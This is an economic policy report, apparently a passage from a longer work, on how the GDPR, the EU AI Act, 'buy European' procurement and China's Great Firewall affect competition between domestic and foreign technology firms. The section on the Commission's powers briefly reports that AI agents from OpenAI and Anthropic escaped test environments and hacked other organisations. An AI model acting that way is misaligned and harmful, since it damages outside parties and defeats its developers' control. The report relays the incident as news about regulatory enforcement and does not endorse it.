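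Those competitors included American firms, such as The Trade Desk, and European ones, such as Denmark's Adform. The law therefore favoured two incumbents over smaller firms on both continents, rather than simply moving business from Europe to America. Because both incumbents were foreign, it did not shield European suppliers from them.

By the end of 2018 websites were using as many suppliers as before the law, and overall concentration had returned to its earlier level, though advertising was still 6% more concentrated. These later figures are weaker evidence than the first week's because the study has no control group, since websites outside Europe also serve Europeans and some changed their practices for everyone. The use of suppliers had been growing by about 6% a year, so even after recovering it may have been lower than it would have been without the law. Peukert and colleagues, whose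 work Johnson and colleagues discuss, recorded what American visitors' browsers contacted and also found that concentration rose, with Google playing the dominant part.

The size of the possible fines also seems to have mattered. In the scans, sites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many suppliers as sites with a mostly European audience. Johnson and colleagues suggest this may be because a fine based on worldwide revenue is large compared with what the first group earns in Europe. In this one respect, the law burdened foreign websites more than European ones.

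### Why the largest suppliers gained

A website that shares its visitors' data with a supplier may be legally liable for what the supplier does with it. A large supplier can afford the lawyers and engineers to reassure its customers, and it may also have a better product. This would help explain why concentration rose by 19% among suppliers that probably handle personal data, but by only 6% among the rest.

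Websites chose their suppliers, and most visitors never saw the list. Some economists had expected a different mechanism, in which people would more readily consent to companies they had heard of, but the evidence for it is weak. Concentration rose about as much on sites without a consent tool as on sites with one. A separate survey of 1,000 popular European sites found none that named its suppliers on the first screen of its consent notice.

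Size also gave Google some control over how other firms complied. In 2018 neither Google nor Facebook had joined the advertising industry's system for passing on visitors' consent choices. Using them therefore meant extra work for websites, but the websites kept them anyway. Start-ups could follow the big platforms' methods of compliance instead of devising their own, but many platforms announced those methods only around the deadline, according to Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*

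Company accounts show a similar difference between large and small firms. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) found that the GDPR reduced the profits of small technology companies by almost twice as much as those of the average company in its sample, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. In the theory of raising rivals' costs, the dominant firm lobbies for the law, but large technology companies could gain an advantage over their competitors from the GDPR without having done so.

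### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) claims that the GDPR eliminated a third of the apps for Android phones. The study tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number available fell by almost a million, or 32%, between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018. About 100,000 apps normally disappeared each quarter, but 600,000 did so around the time the law took effect. The number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%.

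The apps that disappeared had accounted for only about 3% of usage, so few people would have missed them. The fall in new apps could matter much more, because developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so the law discouraged successful apps as well as failures. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. In the study's economic model, a permanent fall in new apps of this size reduces consumers' benefit from apps by about a third.

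Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to work with recent versions of Android, and in 2018 it removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in March, well before the GDPR deadline. Apple had always removed old apps, and the total number in its store barely changed that spring. Europe also produced less than a fifth of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law had caused a third of the world's apps to disappear.

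Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policies and concluded that the timing did not fit, but they did not address this clear-out. They pointed out that apps requesting sensitive data were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as other apps. But Google was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, so this pattern fits either explanation. Their evidence on new apps is better, because the number of new apps halved in Apple's store too. Even there, however, the decline began before the law took effect, perhaps because developers were anticipating it or because the market was maturing.

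The researchers' October 2019 survey of 650 German app developers gives a more modest but more direct measure of the law's effect. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey left out developers who had given up making apps altogether.

European developers got no advantage over foreign ones. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, as did 38% to 50% of apps by developers from India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea and Taiwan. If the GDPR caused the exits, it affected developers in all these places about equally, but Google may have caused them instead, in which case the figures are little evidence of the law's effect.

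### Investment in start-ups

The GDPR also seems to have made it harder for new European firms to raise money. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared European technology start-ups with those in the United States and the rest of the world. After the law took effect, European start-ups made fewer deals with investors and raised less. The effect was strongest for firms that were new, worked with data or sold to consumers.

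The 2025 study by Jia and colleagues compares American and European investors, using deals from 2014 to 2019. Relative to deals for American start-ups, the number of deals for European start-ups led by American investors fell by 21%, and the amount invested fell by 13%. For deals led by European investors, the falls were 13% and 4.5%, and neither was statistically significant. But the chance that a deal combined American and European investors rose by about 37%, mostly because Americans joined deals that Europeans led.

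Investors who know less about European law have more reason to worry about a start-up whose legal position is uncertain, and a local partner can help them judge the risk. The result was almost the opposite of protection for European start-ups, which lost part of their foreign funding while the large foreign companies stayed in their market. That funding is hard to replace because venture capital investment in the EU has averaged 0.2% of GDP over the past decade, compared with 0.7% in the United States. European investors did not make more deals after 2018, even though they faced less competition for them.

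The comparison with America may overstate the loss a little, because a deal that an investor moves from Berlin to Boston counts as both a European loss and an American gain. The American market is much larger, so this double counting should not change the result greatly. The data also end in 2019, so they cannot show whether investors came back once they understood the law better.

### The cost of holding data

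The broadest evidence comes from a large cloud-computing company, which rents out data storage and computing power. Demirer and colleagues, one of whom works at Microsoft, used its billing records for tens of thousands of firms to compare those that used data centres only in Europe with similar firms that used them only in the United States. Before the law, storage and computing use had followed the same trend in both groups. In the law's second year, the comparison implies that European firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing power than they otherwise would have. Manufacturers cut back more than software companies did. Because these falls are relative to American firms, many of the European firms may still have been storing more data each year.

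The researchers then estimated how much the law had added to the cost of data. In simplified form, their model of each firm's choice between computing and data is:

log(*C* / *D*) = *k* + *σ* × log[*p* × (1 + *λ*)]

Here *C* is the computing power the firm uses, *D* is the data it stores, and *p* is the price of storage relative to computing. The firm's usual mix of the two is *k*, *σ* measures how easily it can replace one with the other, and *λ* is the cost the law adds to each unit of data, as a fraction of the price. The researchers estimated *σ* from changes in cloud prices and got values between 0.32 and 0.44, which means firms find it hard to replace data with computing. They then looked at how European firms' mix changed after 2018, subtracted the effects of prices and of the trend among American firms, and attributed the rest to *λ*. If *σ* is 0.4, for example, a *λ* of 22% increases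 the ratio of computing to data by about 8%.

The GDPR made data 22% more expensive to hold on average, with increases of 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest. Its burden fell steadily with firm size, whereas the burden of American regulation as a whole peaks among mid-sized firms. The GDPR estimates cover only costs that grow with the amount of data. Adding fixed costs, such as the data protection officer, would widen the gap between small and large firms.

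But data are a small part of most firms' costs, so the law raised total variable costs by about 0.6% for software companies, 0.2% for other services and 0.1% for manufacturers. Europe's downstream users of data therefore lost little competitiveness, at least in day-to-day running costs. The estimate leaves out multinational companies and any innovations that firms abandoned.

### Weak enforcement and the value of privacy

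Most of these studies cover a period when regulators were hardly enforcing the law. National authorities enforce it, and 21 out of 30 told the EU's central privacy body that they lacked the staff, money or technology to do so. The website industry received no major fines until December 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Websites may have gone back to their old suppliers in 2018 because they saw nobody being punished. Stricter enforcement might have made the rise in concentration last longer, or it might have reduced concentration by harming the largest suppliers most.

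The biggest fines have since gone to American companies. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta, Facebook's owner, a record €1.2 billion, about 1% of its revenue for the previous year. Meta had sent Europeans' data to the United States without adequate protection. The rules on such transfers are the part of the GDPR closest to data localisation. They favour suppliers with data centres in Europe, but those include the big American cloud companies.

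None of the cost estimates includes the value of privacy, the law's main purpose. Demirer and colleagues put the rise in production costs at €18.1 billion a year across the industries they studied, or roughly €35 for each person in the EU, which then included Britain. If people value the extra privacy at more than that, the law could be worth its running costs, though they would have to value it more highly still to make up for the missing apps and start-ups. There is some evidence that privacy improved. The share of new Android apps that asked for sensitive permissions fell from about 50% to 44%, although it had already been falling. Some of the business that advertising suppliers lost may have depended on tracking people who would have objected if they had known.

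The GDPR may have helped European firms in ways that these studies don't measure. It replaced a 1995 directive that each country had put into law differently, so a small company selling across borders has fewer versions of the rules to learn. Brazil, Japan and South Korea have used it as a model, and a European firm that complies at home has already done some of the work of complying there, although the same is true of Google and Facebook.

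### Proposals to lighten the law

Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness named the regulatory burden on young technology companies as one reason the EU lags behind the United States. In May 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax the GDPR's record-keeping duty. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees already have an exemption, but it rarely helps them because it excludes those that process personal data regularly. The proposal would raise the limit to 750 employees and require records only for high-risk uses of data. A broader package proposed in November 2025 would require firms to report a data breach to regulators only if it posed a high risk to people, and would give them 96 hours instead of 72.

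The wider exemption would remove a largely fixed cost from smaller firms, and the evidence suggests that relief for these firms would help competition most. Websites would still worry about sharing data with a little-known supplier, and might worry more if it kept no records. The looser rules on breaches would apply to companies of every size, so Google and Meta would benefit too.

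## The European Union's AI Act and the preference for European suppliers

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages, and in July 2026 the EU postponed and softened parts of it. Like the GDPR, it applies to both domestic and foreign firms, but some American critics call it protectionist. Many European companies say it holds them back. European governments have begun to favour European suppliers when they buy cloud computing and AI, which does shield domestic producers from foreign competition.

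### Duties for developers of AI models

The Act has separate rules for AI models and for their uses. A general-purpose model can perform many tasks, and other companies build it into their own products. Under the current text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), any company that offers such a model in the EU must document how it trained and tested the model, inform the companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, who keeps the documentation available to regulators for 10 years.

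Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. For most language models, a rule of thumb gives the amount of computation, *C*:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold.

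The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, though it can argue that its model is an exception. It must test the model for dangers, reduce any it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and hacking. The Commission can also apply these duties to a smaller model or change the threshold. Computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold will gradually cover smaller developers.

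Developers of open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, do not have to supply the documentation or appoint a representative if the licence is free and lets people modify and share the model. They must still publish the training summary and respect copyright, and these exemptions do not apply if the model poses a systemic risk.

Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral signed it, but Meta refused.

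### High-risk uses and the new dates

The rules for high-risk uses affect many more companies. The fields they cover include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Software that ranks job applicants is a typical case. The rules also cover AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices.

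The company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the system is accurate and secure. It must also have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. It must show that the system meets the requirements before selling it. Businesses that use the system have lighter duties, such as following the instructions and having a competent person supervise it.

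These rules were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards explaining how companies could comply were late. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, states in its preamble that this and other delays made the burden "heavier than expected". The table combines the original timetable with the new dates in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

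| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as exploiting people's vulnerabilities |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties; disclosure of deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
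| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

These rules do not apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the rules start, unless the supplier later modifies them substantially. Suppliers to public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. A company that launches hiring software in 2027 can therefore avoid costs that a rival launching the same product in 2028 must pay. This favours established firms over new ones, regardless of their nationality.

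Other parts of the Act help smaller firms. Small and medium-sized enterprises could already use simpler documentation and get priority access to "regulatory sandboxes", where regulators supervise the testing of new products. Since July 2026 most of this relief has also covered "small mid-caps", firms with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or assets of up to €129 million. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules are usually capped at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for these firms the cap is whichever is lower. A firm with a turnover of €20 million therefore risks a fine of up to €600,000 instead of €15 million.

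The EU extended the relief because firms that outgrew the old limit suddenly faced the same rules as large companies. The new limit moves that problem from 250 employees to 750. But losing simpler paperwork probably discourages growth less than the duties French firms take on when they reach 50 workers.

### The Commission's powers

The European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine a model and its source code, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice".

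The first investigations are likely to target American companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that might start in December 2026 or January 2027. The companies' AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations in the summer of 2026. The Commission's spokesperson said the Commission had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies.

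The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a product goes on the market, and lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk. Both companies disclosed the break-ins themselves, so the Commission has an obvious reason to investigate that is unrelated to their nationality. How it treats a European developer after a similar incident will be a better test of its fairness.

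### How much compliance costs

The official estimate of compliance costs comes from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment of its first draft of the Act. The assessment assumed that a typical high-risk system costs €170,000 to develop. Meeting the requirements would add €6,000–7,000, and checking that the system met them would add another €3,000–7,500. The Commission expected 5–15% of AI applications to be high-risk and put the total cost of meeting the requirements at €100–500 million by 2025. It assumed that companies would do some of the required work anyway.

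In the same year, the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Washington think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), estimated a much higher cost of €31 billion to Europe over five years. It also estimated that the Act would reduce AI investment by almost 20%. A business with turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to offer one high-risk system.

Both sides relied on the same study, which consultants had written for the Commission. The consultants estimated that meeting the requirements from scratch would cost about 17% of a high-risk system's price. They later objected that the critics had misused this figure, which applies only to high-risk systems and only to companies that do none of the required work already. If high-risk systems account for 5–15% of AI spending, a 17% overhead on them adds only about 1–2.5% to the total.

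The figure of €400,000 for a small business is easier to defend. The consultants estimated that a quality management system costs €193,000–330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. A company that already has one, such as a maker of medical devices, would only need to extend it. A software start-up would probably have to build one, and the cost would be much the same for one product as for several. A set-up cost of €330,000 is 3.3% of annual turnover for a firm that turns over €10 million, and 0.03% for a firm that turns over €1 billion.

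The official estimate is therefore the better guide to the cost for the economy, while the critics' figure better reflects the costs a small newcomer might face. Both predate the rules for general-purpose models and the 2026 relief, and neither includes the harm the Act may prevent. Bruegel's *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union’s digital deregulation push* (2025) criticises the Commission's recent plans to cut digital regulation for similarly lacking a rigorous analysis of what the cuts would achieve and who would gain or lose.

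### Is the Act protectionist?

ITIF calls European digital rules "non-tariff attacks" on American technology companies. Most critics say that heavy regulation has weakened Europe's technology sector. Auer, of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research group, told the House Judiciary Committee that the sector's weakness also leads to heavy regulation, because domestic reforms provoke fierce opposition, while foreign technology companies are an easy target and a source of revenue from fines. Farrand and Carrapico, academics cited in *Searching for European Alternatives*, similarly see "regulatory mercantilism" in EU policies that treat foreign companies as threats and favour domestic ones.

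The history of the Act partly supports Auer's account of the politics. Late in the negotiations, in 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for general-purpose models. By then Europe had its own developers to worry about, chiefly Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the main duties for two years. But if the Act were protectionist, it would be odd for so many European firms to ask for a delay. Firms can misjudge their own interests, and their rivals' costs may rise more than theirs, so their objections are better evidence about the Act's intent than about its effect.

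As with Europe's diesel rules, the Act could protect domestic firms without anyone intending it. Its wording gives European firms little advantage. It covers suppliers "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union", and the only duty specific to foreign developers is to appoint a representative. The cost of doing so is trivial for OpenAI but might matter to a small Canadian or Israeli developer. The systemic-risk duties fall mainly on American companies because they train most of the largest models sold in Europe, but European models above the threshold face them too.

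Large American developers can also spread their compliance costs over worldwide sales. A European start-up usually sells at home first, so the Act covers most or all of its business from the beginning, while an American start-up can grow in its own market and deal with the Act later. The high-risk rules also burden downstream users, such as European banks that assess borrowers with AI, whoever supplied the software.

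Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) offers a more hopeful view. It suggests that implementing the Act promptly would give European start-ups a stable home market to grow in before foreign competitors fully adapt. This resembles the infant-industry argument, with unfamiliar rules protecting young firms instead of a tariff. The argument depends on foreign firms adapting slowly, but the biggest American developers signed the code of practice within weeks of its publication. Other firms have an extra 16 months to adapt because the high-risk rules were postponed.

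On balance, the Act probably does little to shield European firms from foreign ones. It is more likely to give large firms an advantage over small ones, and the largest AI firms are American.

### When strict rules could pay

A government that did want to use AI rules as protection would face a trade-off. Papyshev and Chan (2026) analyse it with game theory in *AI regulatory strategies for digital sovereignty*. In their model, an EU regulator chooses strict or light rules, and European and American firms then compete for the EU market. A firm wins a larger share the better its AI is compared with its rival's, after accounting for how much the rules reduce the quality of each. The regulator wants European firms to have a large share of the home market, but it also wants Europeans to have access to the best technology.

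Papyshev and Chan find that strict rules are rational only if they burden foreign firms disproportionately and those firms' technological lead is significant but not overwhelming.

An original example with invented numbers and a simpler payoff than Papyshev and Chan's shows how both conditions can arise. Suppose that a European product with a quality score of 10 competes with an American product, and that each firm's market share equals its product's share of their combined quality score. Strict rules lower the European score by 10% and the American score by 25%. The regulator's payoff is the average quality of the products people use, plus 8 points if the European firm survives, which requires at least 30% of the market.

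| American score before the rules | European share, light rules | European share, strict rules | Payoff, light rules | Payoff, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 40% | 44% | 21.0 | 18.3 |
| 25 | 29% | 32% | 20.7 | 23.6 |
| 60 | 14% | 17% | 52.9 | 39.0 |

When the American score is 15, the European firm survives anyway, so strict rules only make everyone's products worse. At 60, the European firm fails under either set of rules. At 25, strict rules reduce average quality from 20.7 to 15.6, but they keep the European firm in business, and the extra 8 points outweigh the loss. Strict rules are better only if the American product is between about 2.3 and 2.8 times as good as the European one.

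If strict rules instead lowered both scores by 25%, the European share would stay at 29% and the payoff would fall from 20.7 to 15.5, so the regulator would make the technology worse without helping the domestic firm.

The AI Act does not clearly meet either condition. The GDPR was also strict, and Google and Facebook gained on their rivals under it. European companies have no model that matches the latest from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the American lead at the frontier may already be too large for strict rules to help them. The gap is probably smaller in specialised products, such as factory software, where European firms know their customers well.

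Papyshev and Chan add that the outcome depends on cooperation across the Atlantic, because a policy that wins market share at home might provoke retaliation. The regulator in their model weighs market share against access to technology, but a real regulator must also consider the harm that safety rules prevent. Strict rules might be worthwhile for that reason even if they never helped a European firm.

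### The Brussels effect

Rules that cost European firms money at home might still help them abroad if other countries adopted the same ones. In 2012, the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the spread of European rules to other countries the Brussels effect. Mok's *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* attributes it to the size of the European market, which lets the EU influence other countries without coercion or diplomacy. After the GDPR, many multinational companies applied European standards elsewhere, and many governments copied the law. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicted that both would happen with parts of the AI Act.

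A company applies European rules worldwide when that costs less than keeping a separate European version. Suppose a separate version would cost €30 million a year. If following European rules everywhere would cost the company €20 million a year in other markets, it will sell a single version. If it would cost €100 million, the company will make two versions, or leave Europe if its yearly profit there, before the expense of a separate version, is below €30 million.

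For AI, the result depends on the type of duty. A developer normally trains one model for the whole world, so a safety evaluation or a summary of training data made for the EU describes the model that everyone uses. Developers can more easily restrict features by region. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation there.

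Mok believes the effect is weaker for AI than it was for earlier digital services. The United States and China now compete through subsidies and export controls, and many countries want their own models, trained on their own languages. Europe's example has also lost some appeal because its own governments and companies complain of overregulation. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* attributes the effect to the EU's market and its reputation as a regulator. Postponing the high-risk rules before they took effect is unlikely to have helped that reputation.

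In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold argue that neither the EU nor the United States will manage to impose its rules on everyone, because other countries have too much at stake. They expect regulation to fragment, with occasional cooperation, and think some countries may accept worse AI models in exchange for a stronger position against their rivals.

Still, the effect has not disappeared. Like the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, imposes special duties on higher-risk uses and requires large foreign suppliers to appoint a local representative. European exporters gain a head start there mainly over companies that have stayed out of Europe, as they did in countries that copied the GDPR.

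### Buying European

Public purchasing gives governments a more direct way to help domestic suppliers. France has a security certificate called SecNumCloud for cloud services that handle sensitive data. To qualify, a provider must have its headquarters in the EU, and non-EU shareholders may own at most 24% each and 39% together. Like the American bill on Chinese-linked cars, the rule depends on who owns the supplier, but it affects only customers that need or want a certified service.

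The EU is also moving towards a preference for European suppliers. In October 2025 the Commission invited bids for up to €180 million of cloud services for EU institutions. It scored bidders partly on "sovereignty", which included their exposure to foreign law and reliance on non-European suppliers. It has also drawn up a Cloud and AI Development Act, the centrepiece of its "Tech Sovereignty" package. When it announced its plans for the act in 2025, it said that a narrow set of highly critical uses should have secure cloud capacity based in the EU.

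The effect of a preference for European suppliers depends on how "European" is defined. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already qualify if a data centre in Europe is enough. They do not qualify if the supplier must be European-owned, but they can license their technology to companies that are. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, sells services that run on Google's cloud software and has obtained the SecNumCloud certificate. Japanese carmakers got around American import limits in a similar way, by building factories in the United States. The arrangement gives French customers American technology under French control, but it does less for European companies that write their own software.

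Trade law gives governments more freedom in their own purchases than in regulating private ones. But the EU and the United States have signed a WTO agreement that opens much of their public purchasing to each other's firms, with an exception for essential security. A preference for European suppliers of military or intelligence systems would therefore be easier to defend than one for school software.

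A purchasing preference leaves private businesses free to choose the best supplier, so it costs downstream users less than a ban or tariff would. Taxpayers and public services bear most of the cost. In return, European suppliers get reliable customers, which may help them attract investors and learn faster. Some private companies may also prefer a supplier that a government trusts.

ICLE's *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026) warns that the disadvantage of preferring European suppliers is growing because, over the previous year, the most capable AI models became much more economically valuable than merely good ones. Five years ago, a public agency that chose a European cloud provider over an American one might have paid more for similar storage. Today, an agency that cannot use the best models may be unable to automate some of its work. *Understanding Digital Sovereignty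 in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that protectionist policies also split up markets, lose economies of scale and favour a few selected companies. Those companies then have a reason to seek political support and label their products "sovereign" instead of improving them.

### The American order of June 2026

Supporters of European suppliers argue that dependability can matter more than quality, and their best example is an American order of 12 June 2026. The Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. The United States had previously applied export controls to AI chips, but never to a model. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone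 because it could not check its users' nationality in real time.

By the start of July the department had reversed its ban on Fable 5, but Graylin and Rosenwasser believe the lost trust will be hard to regain. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model and advertised that customers could run it on their own computers regardless of borders. Japan's Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Such models take more than a day to develop, so the order can have affected only when and how the companies sold them. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that governments abroad worry about an American "kill switch" over AI models, which strengthens their interest in suppliers of their own.

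A model that runs on an American company's servers can stop working within a day, whereas a solar panel that is already installed would keep working. A hospital or tax office that has reorganised its work around the model would have to find a replacement at once.

Buying from European suppliers would not always have helped. A French data centre that runs an American model still depends on the American company's permission, as does a European start-up that builds its product on one. A model with an entirely European supply chain is hard to find. Brookings (2026) concludes that complete self-sufficiency in AI is "structurally infeasible for almost any country", since even the leading powers depend on others for some part of the technology. It accepts that governments often have legitimate reasons to want more control, but warns that "sovereign AI" can become a vehicle for protectionism.

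A preference for European AI is insurance against losing access to American models, so its cost has to be weighed against that risk. Suppose that using a less capable European model costs an agency €2 million a year in lost productivity, and that suddenly losing its American model would cost €20 million. Switching is worthwhile only if the chance of a cut-off is above 10% a year. If the agency could instead keep a European or open-weight model ready as a backup for €200,000 a year, and the backup prevented most of the loss, even a chance of a few per cent would justify the expense. The June order was reversed within weeks, which also suggests that some cut-offs will be short enough for a backup to suffice.

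The case for a fully European supplier is strongest where even a short interruption could be disastrous, or where a foreign government might want to read the data. Most uses of AI by public bodies, such as summarising documents, meet neither condition.

### Why Europe lags in AI

Foundation models are the large models on which other AI products depend. Euronews (2026) counts 40 from the United States, 15 from China and three from all of Europe. It blames Europe's low number on regulation and the differences between 27 national systems, which it says drive talent and capital elsewhere. The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union’s AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the EU has focused on regulating what AI produces and neglected what developers need, such as capital, computing power, data and talent.

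The AI Act itself cannot explain much of the gap. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost three years before the Act imposed any duty on a general-purpose model, and the high-risk rules have not yet taken effect. Companies may have held back because they expected the rules, but American firms already led by then. Britain never adopted the Act, and Google has owned its best-known AI developer, DeepMind, since 2014. Older laws may have done more harm. The GDPR, which Britain kept, made data more expensive to hold and discouraged some American investment in European start-ups.

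Lack of capital is probably the biggest obstacle to building frontier models in Europe. According to Funcas, American private investment in generative AI exceeded that of the EU and Britain combined by $25.5 billion in 2024. Regulation may explain part of the difference, because investors avoid places where they expect rules to reduce their returns. But Europe's venture capital industry was much smaller than America's long before anyone proposed to regulate AI. European pension funds put little money into start-ups, and companies that need very large sums often turn to American investors.

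Energy is a smaller part of the explanation. Draghi's 2024 report found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. A 100-megawatt data centre uses about 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, so an extra €50 per megawatt-hour adds roughly €44 million to its annual costs. That is a serious disadvantage, but the chips and buildings for such a centre cost several billion euros. Long waits for a grid connection may deter investors more than the price of power, since chips lose value while they stand idle.

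Fragmentation hurts companies that have a product and want to grow. A start-up in Portugal that wants customers in Germany and Poland must deal with different languages, tax systems, employment laws and public purchasers. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that barriers between EU countries are equivalent to a tariff of about 44% on goods and 110% on services. It inferred these barriers from how little the countries trade with each other, so the estimates also include the effects of differences in language and taste that no law could remove. Even if the true figure for services were half as large, it would still be higher than most foreign tariffs on European firms.

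The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise identifies underfunding, separate national markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure as the main obstacles. It fears that the EU will weaken its safeguards and remain just as dependent. This fear is reasonable for frontier models, because savings on compliance would not fund a data centre. But a compliance bill of several hundred thousand euros could stop a small company from launching hiring or medical software.

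## China's approval system for AI and its blocked foreign services

China keeps most large foreign internet services out of its market, and since 2023 it has required public AI services to pass a government review. Its AI firms have nonetheless become strong competitors abroad, especially in open-weight models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, released in July 2026 by the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable American models. The success of China's AI firms is an apparent counterexample to the claim that protection harms competitiveness.

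### Blocked search engines and social networks

The Chinese government filters internet traffic that crosses the country's border through a system widely called the Great Firewall. It has blocked Facebook, Twitter and YouTube since 2009. Google closed its mainland search engine in 2010 after a dispute over censorship and hacking, and in 2014 the government blocked nearly all of Google's remaining services. The firewall's main purpose is to control information, and it also blocks foreign newspapers that threaten no Chinese industry. But blocked websites cannot compete with Chinese ones, so the firewall keeps out foreign competition much as a prohibitively high tariff would.

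ITIF, the think tank that also objects to Europe's digital rules, calls this censorship a non-tariff barrier and thinks trade law is unlikely to remove it. Testimony to the Senate Finance Committee in 2020 estimated that Google lost $32.5 billion in search revenue from 2013 to 2019. Any such estimate depends on a guess about how much of the market Google would have kept, and its Chinese competitor Baidu already led it in 2010.

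Chinese internet companies protected by the firewall have had very different results abroad. Baidu faced little competition in search after Google left China, and it has won few users elsewhere. ByteDance had to compete with Tencent, Kuaishou and others for viewers at home, and its app TikTok became one of the most popular in the world. The firewall protected both companies, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

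### The effect of losing Google on Chinese inventors

Zheng and Wang (2020), in *Shadow of the Great Firewall*, used China's 2014 block on Google to study what happens to innovation when inventors lose a research tool. They note that some people expected little effect because researchers could still visit scientific websites and databases directly, while others pointed out that Chinese scientists relied on Google for both business information and scientific knowledge.

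The study matched patents from China with similar patents from nearby regions that kept Google, and compared how the two groups changed after the block. In an invented example, the share of patents drawing on unfamiliar fields falls from 30% to 27% in China after the block, but rises from 30% to 32% in the nearby regions. The estimated effect is a fall of five percentage points, because China's share would presumably have risen by two points without the block.

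Zheng and Wang found that after the block, Chinese inventors drew less on technologies and ideas far from those they already knew. The effect was smaller for inventors with many collaborators, who could presumably learn of distant ideas from colleagues, and larger in fields close to basic science. The block came as a surprise, so inventors are unlikely to have changed their habits in advance, which makes the comparison more convincing. But the result could still reflect any other change in 2014 that affected only China. The study measures how widely inventors searched, which is only one part of successful innovation.

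Hussinger and Palladini (2024) made a similar comparison for academic economists in *Information accessibility and knowledge creation*. They found that economists in China produced less research, relative to those in neighbouring regions, after Google's services had gone. One Chinese scientist complained to a Chinese newspaper, in an article relayed by China Digital Times, that it is very hard to lead the world in research without knowing what others have achieved.

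The inventors and economists in these studies were downstream users. They were left worse off so that the government could control information, and Baidu gained a market.

### How a public AI service gets approved

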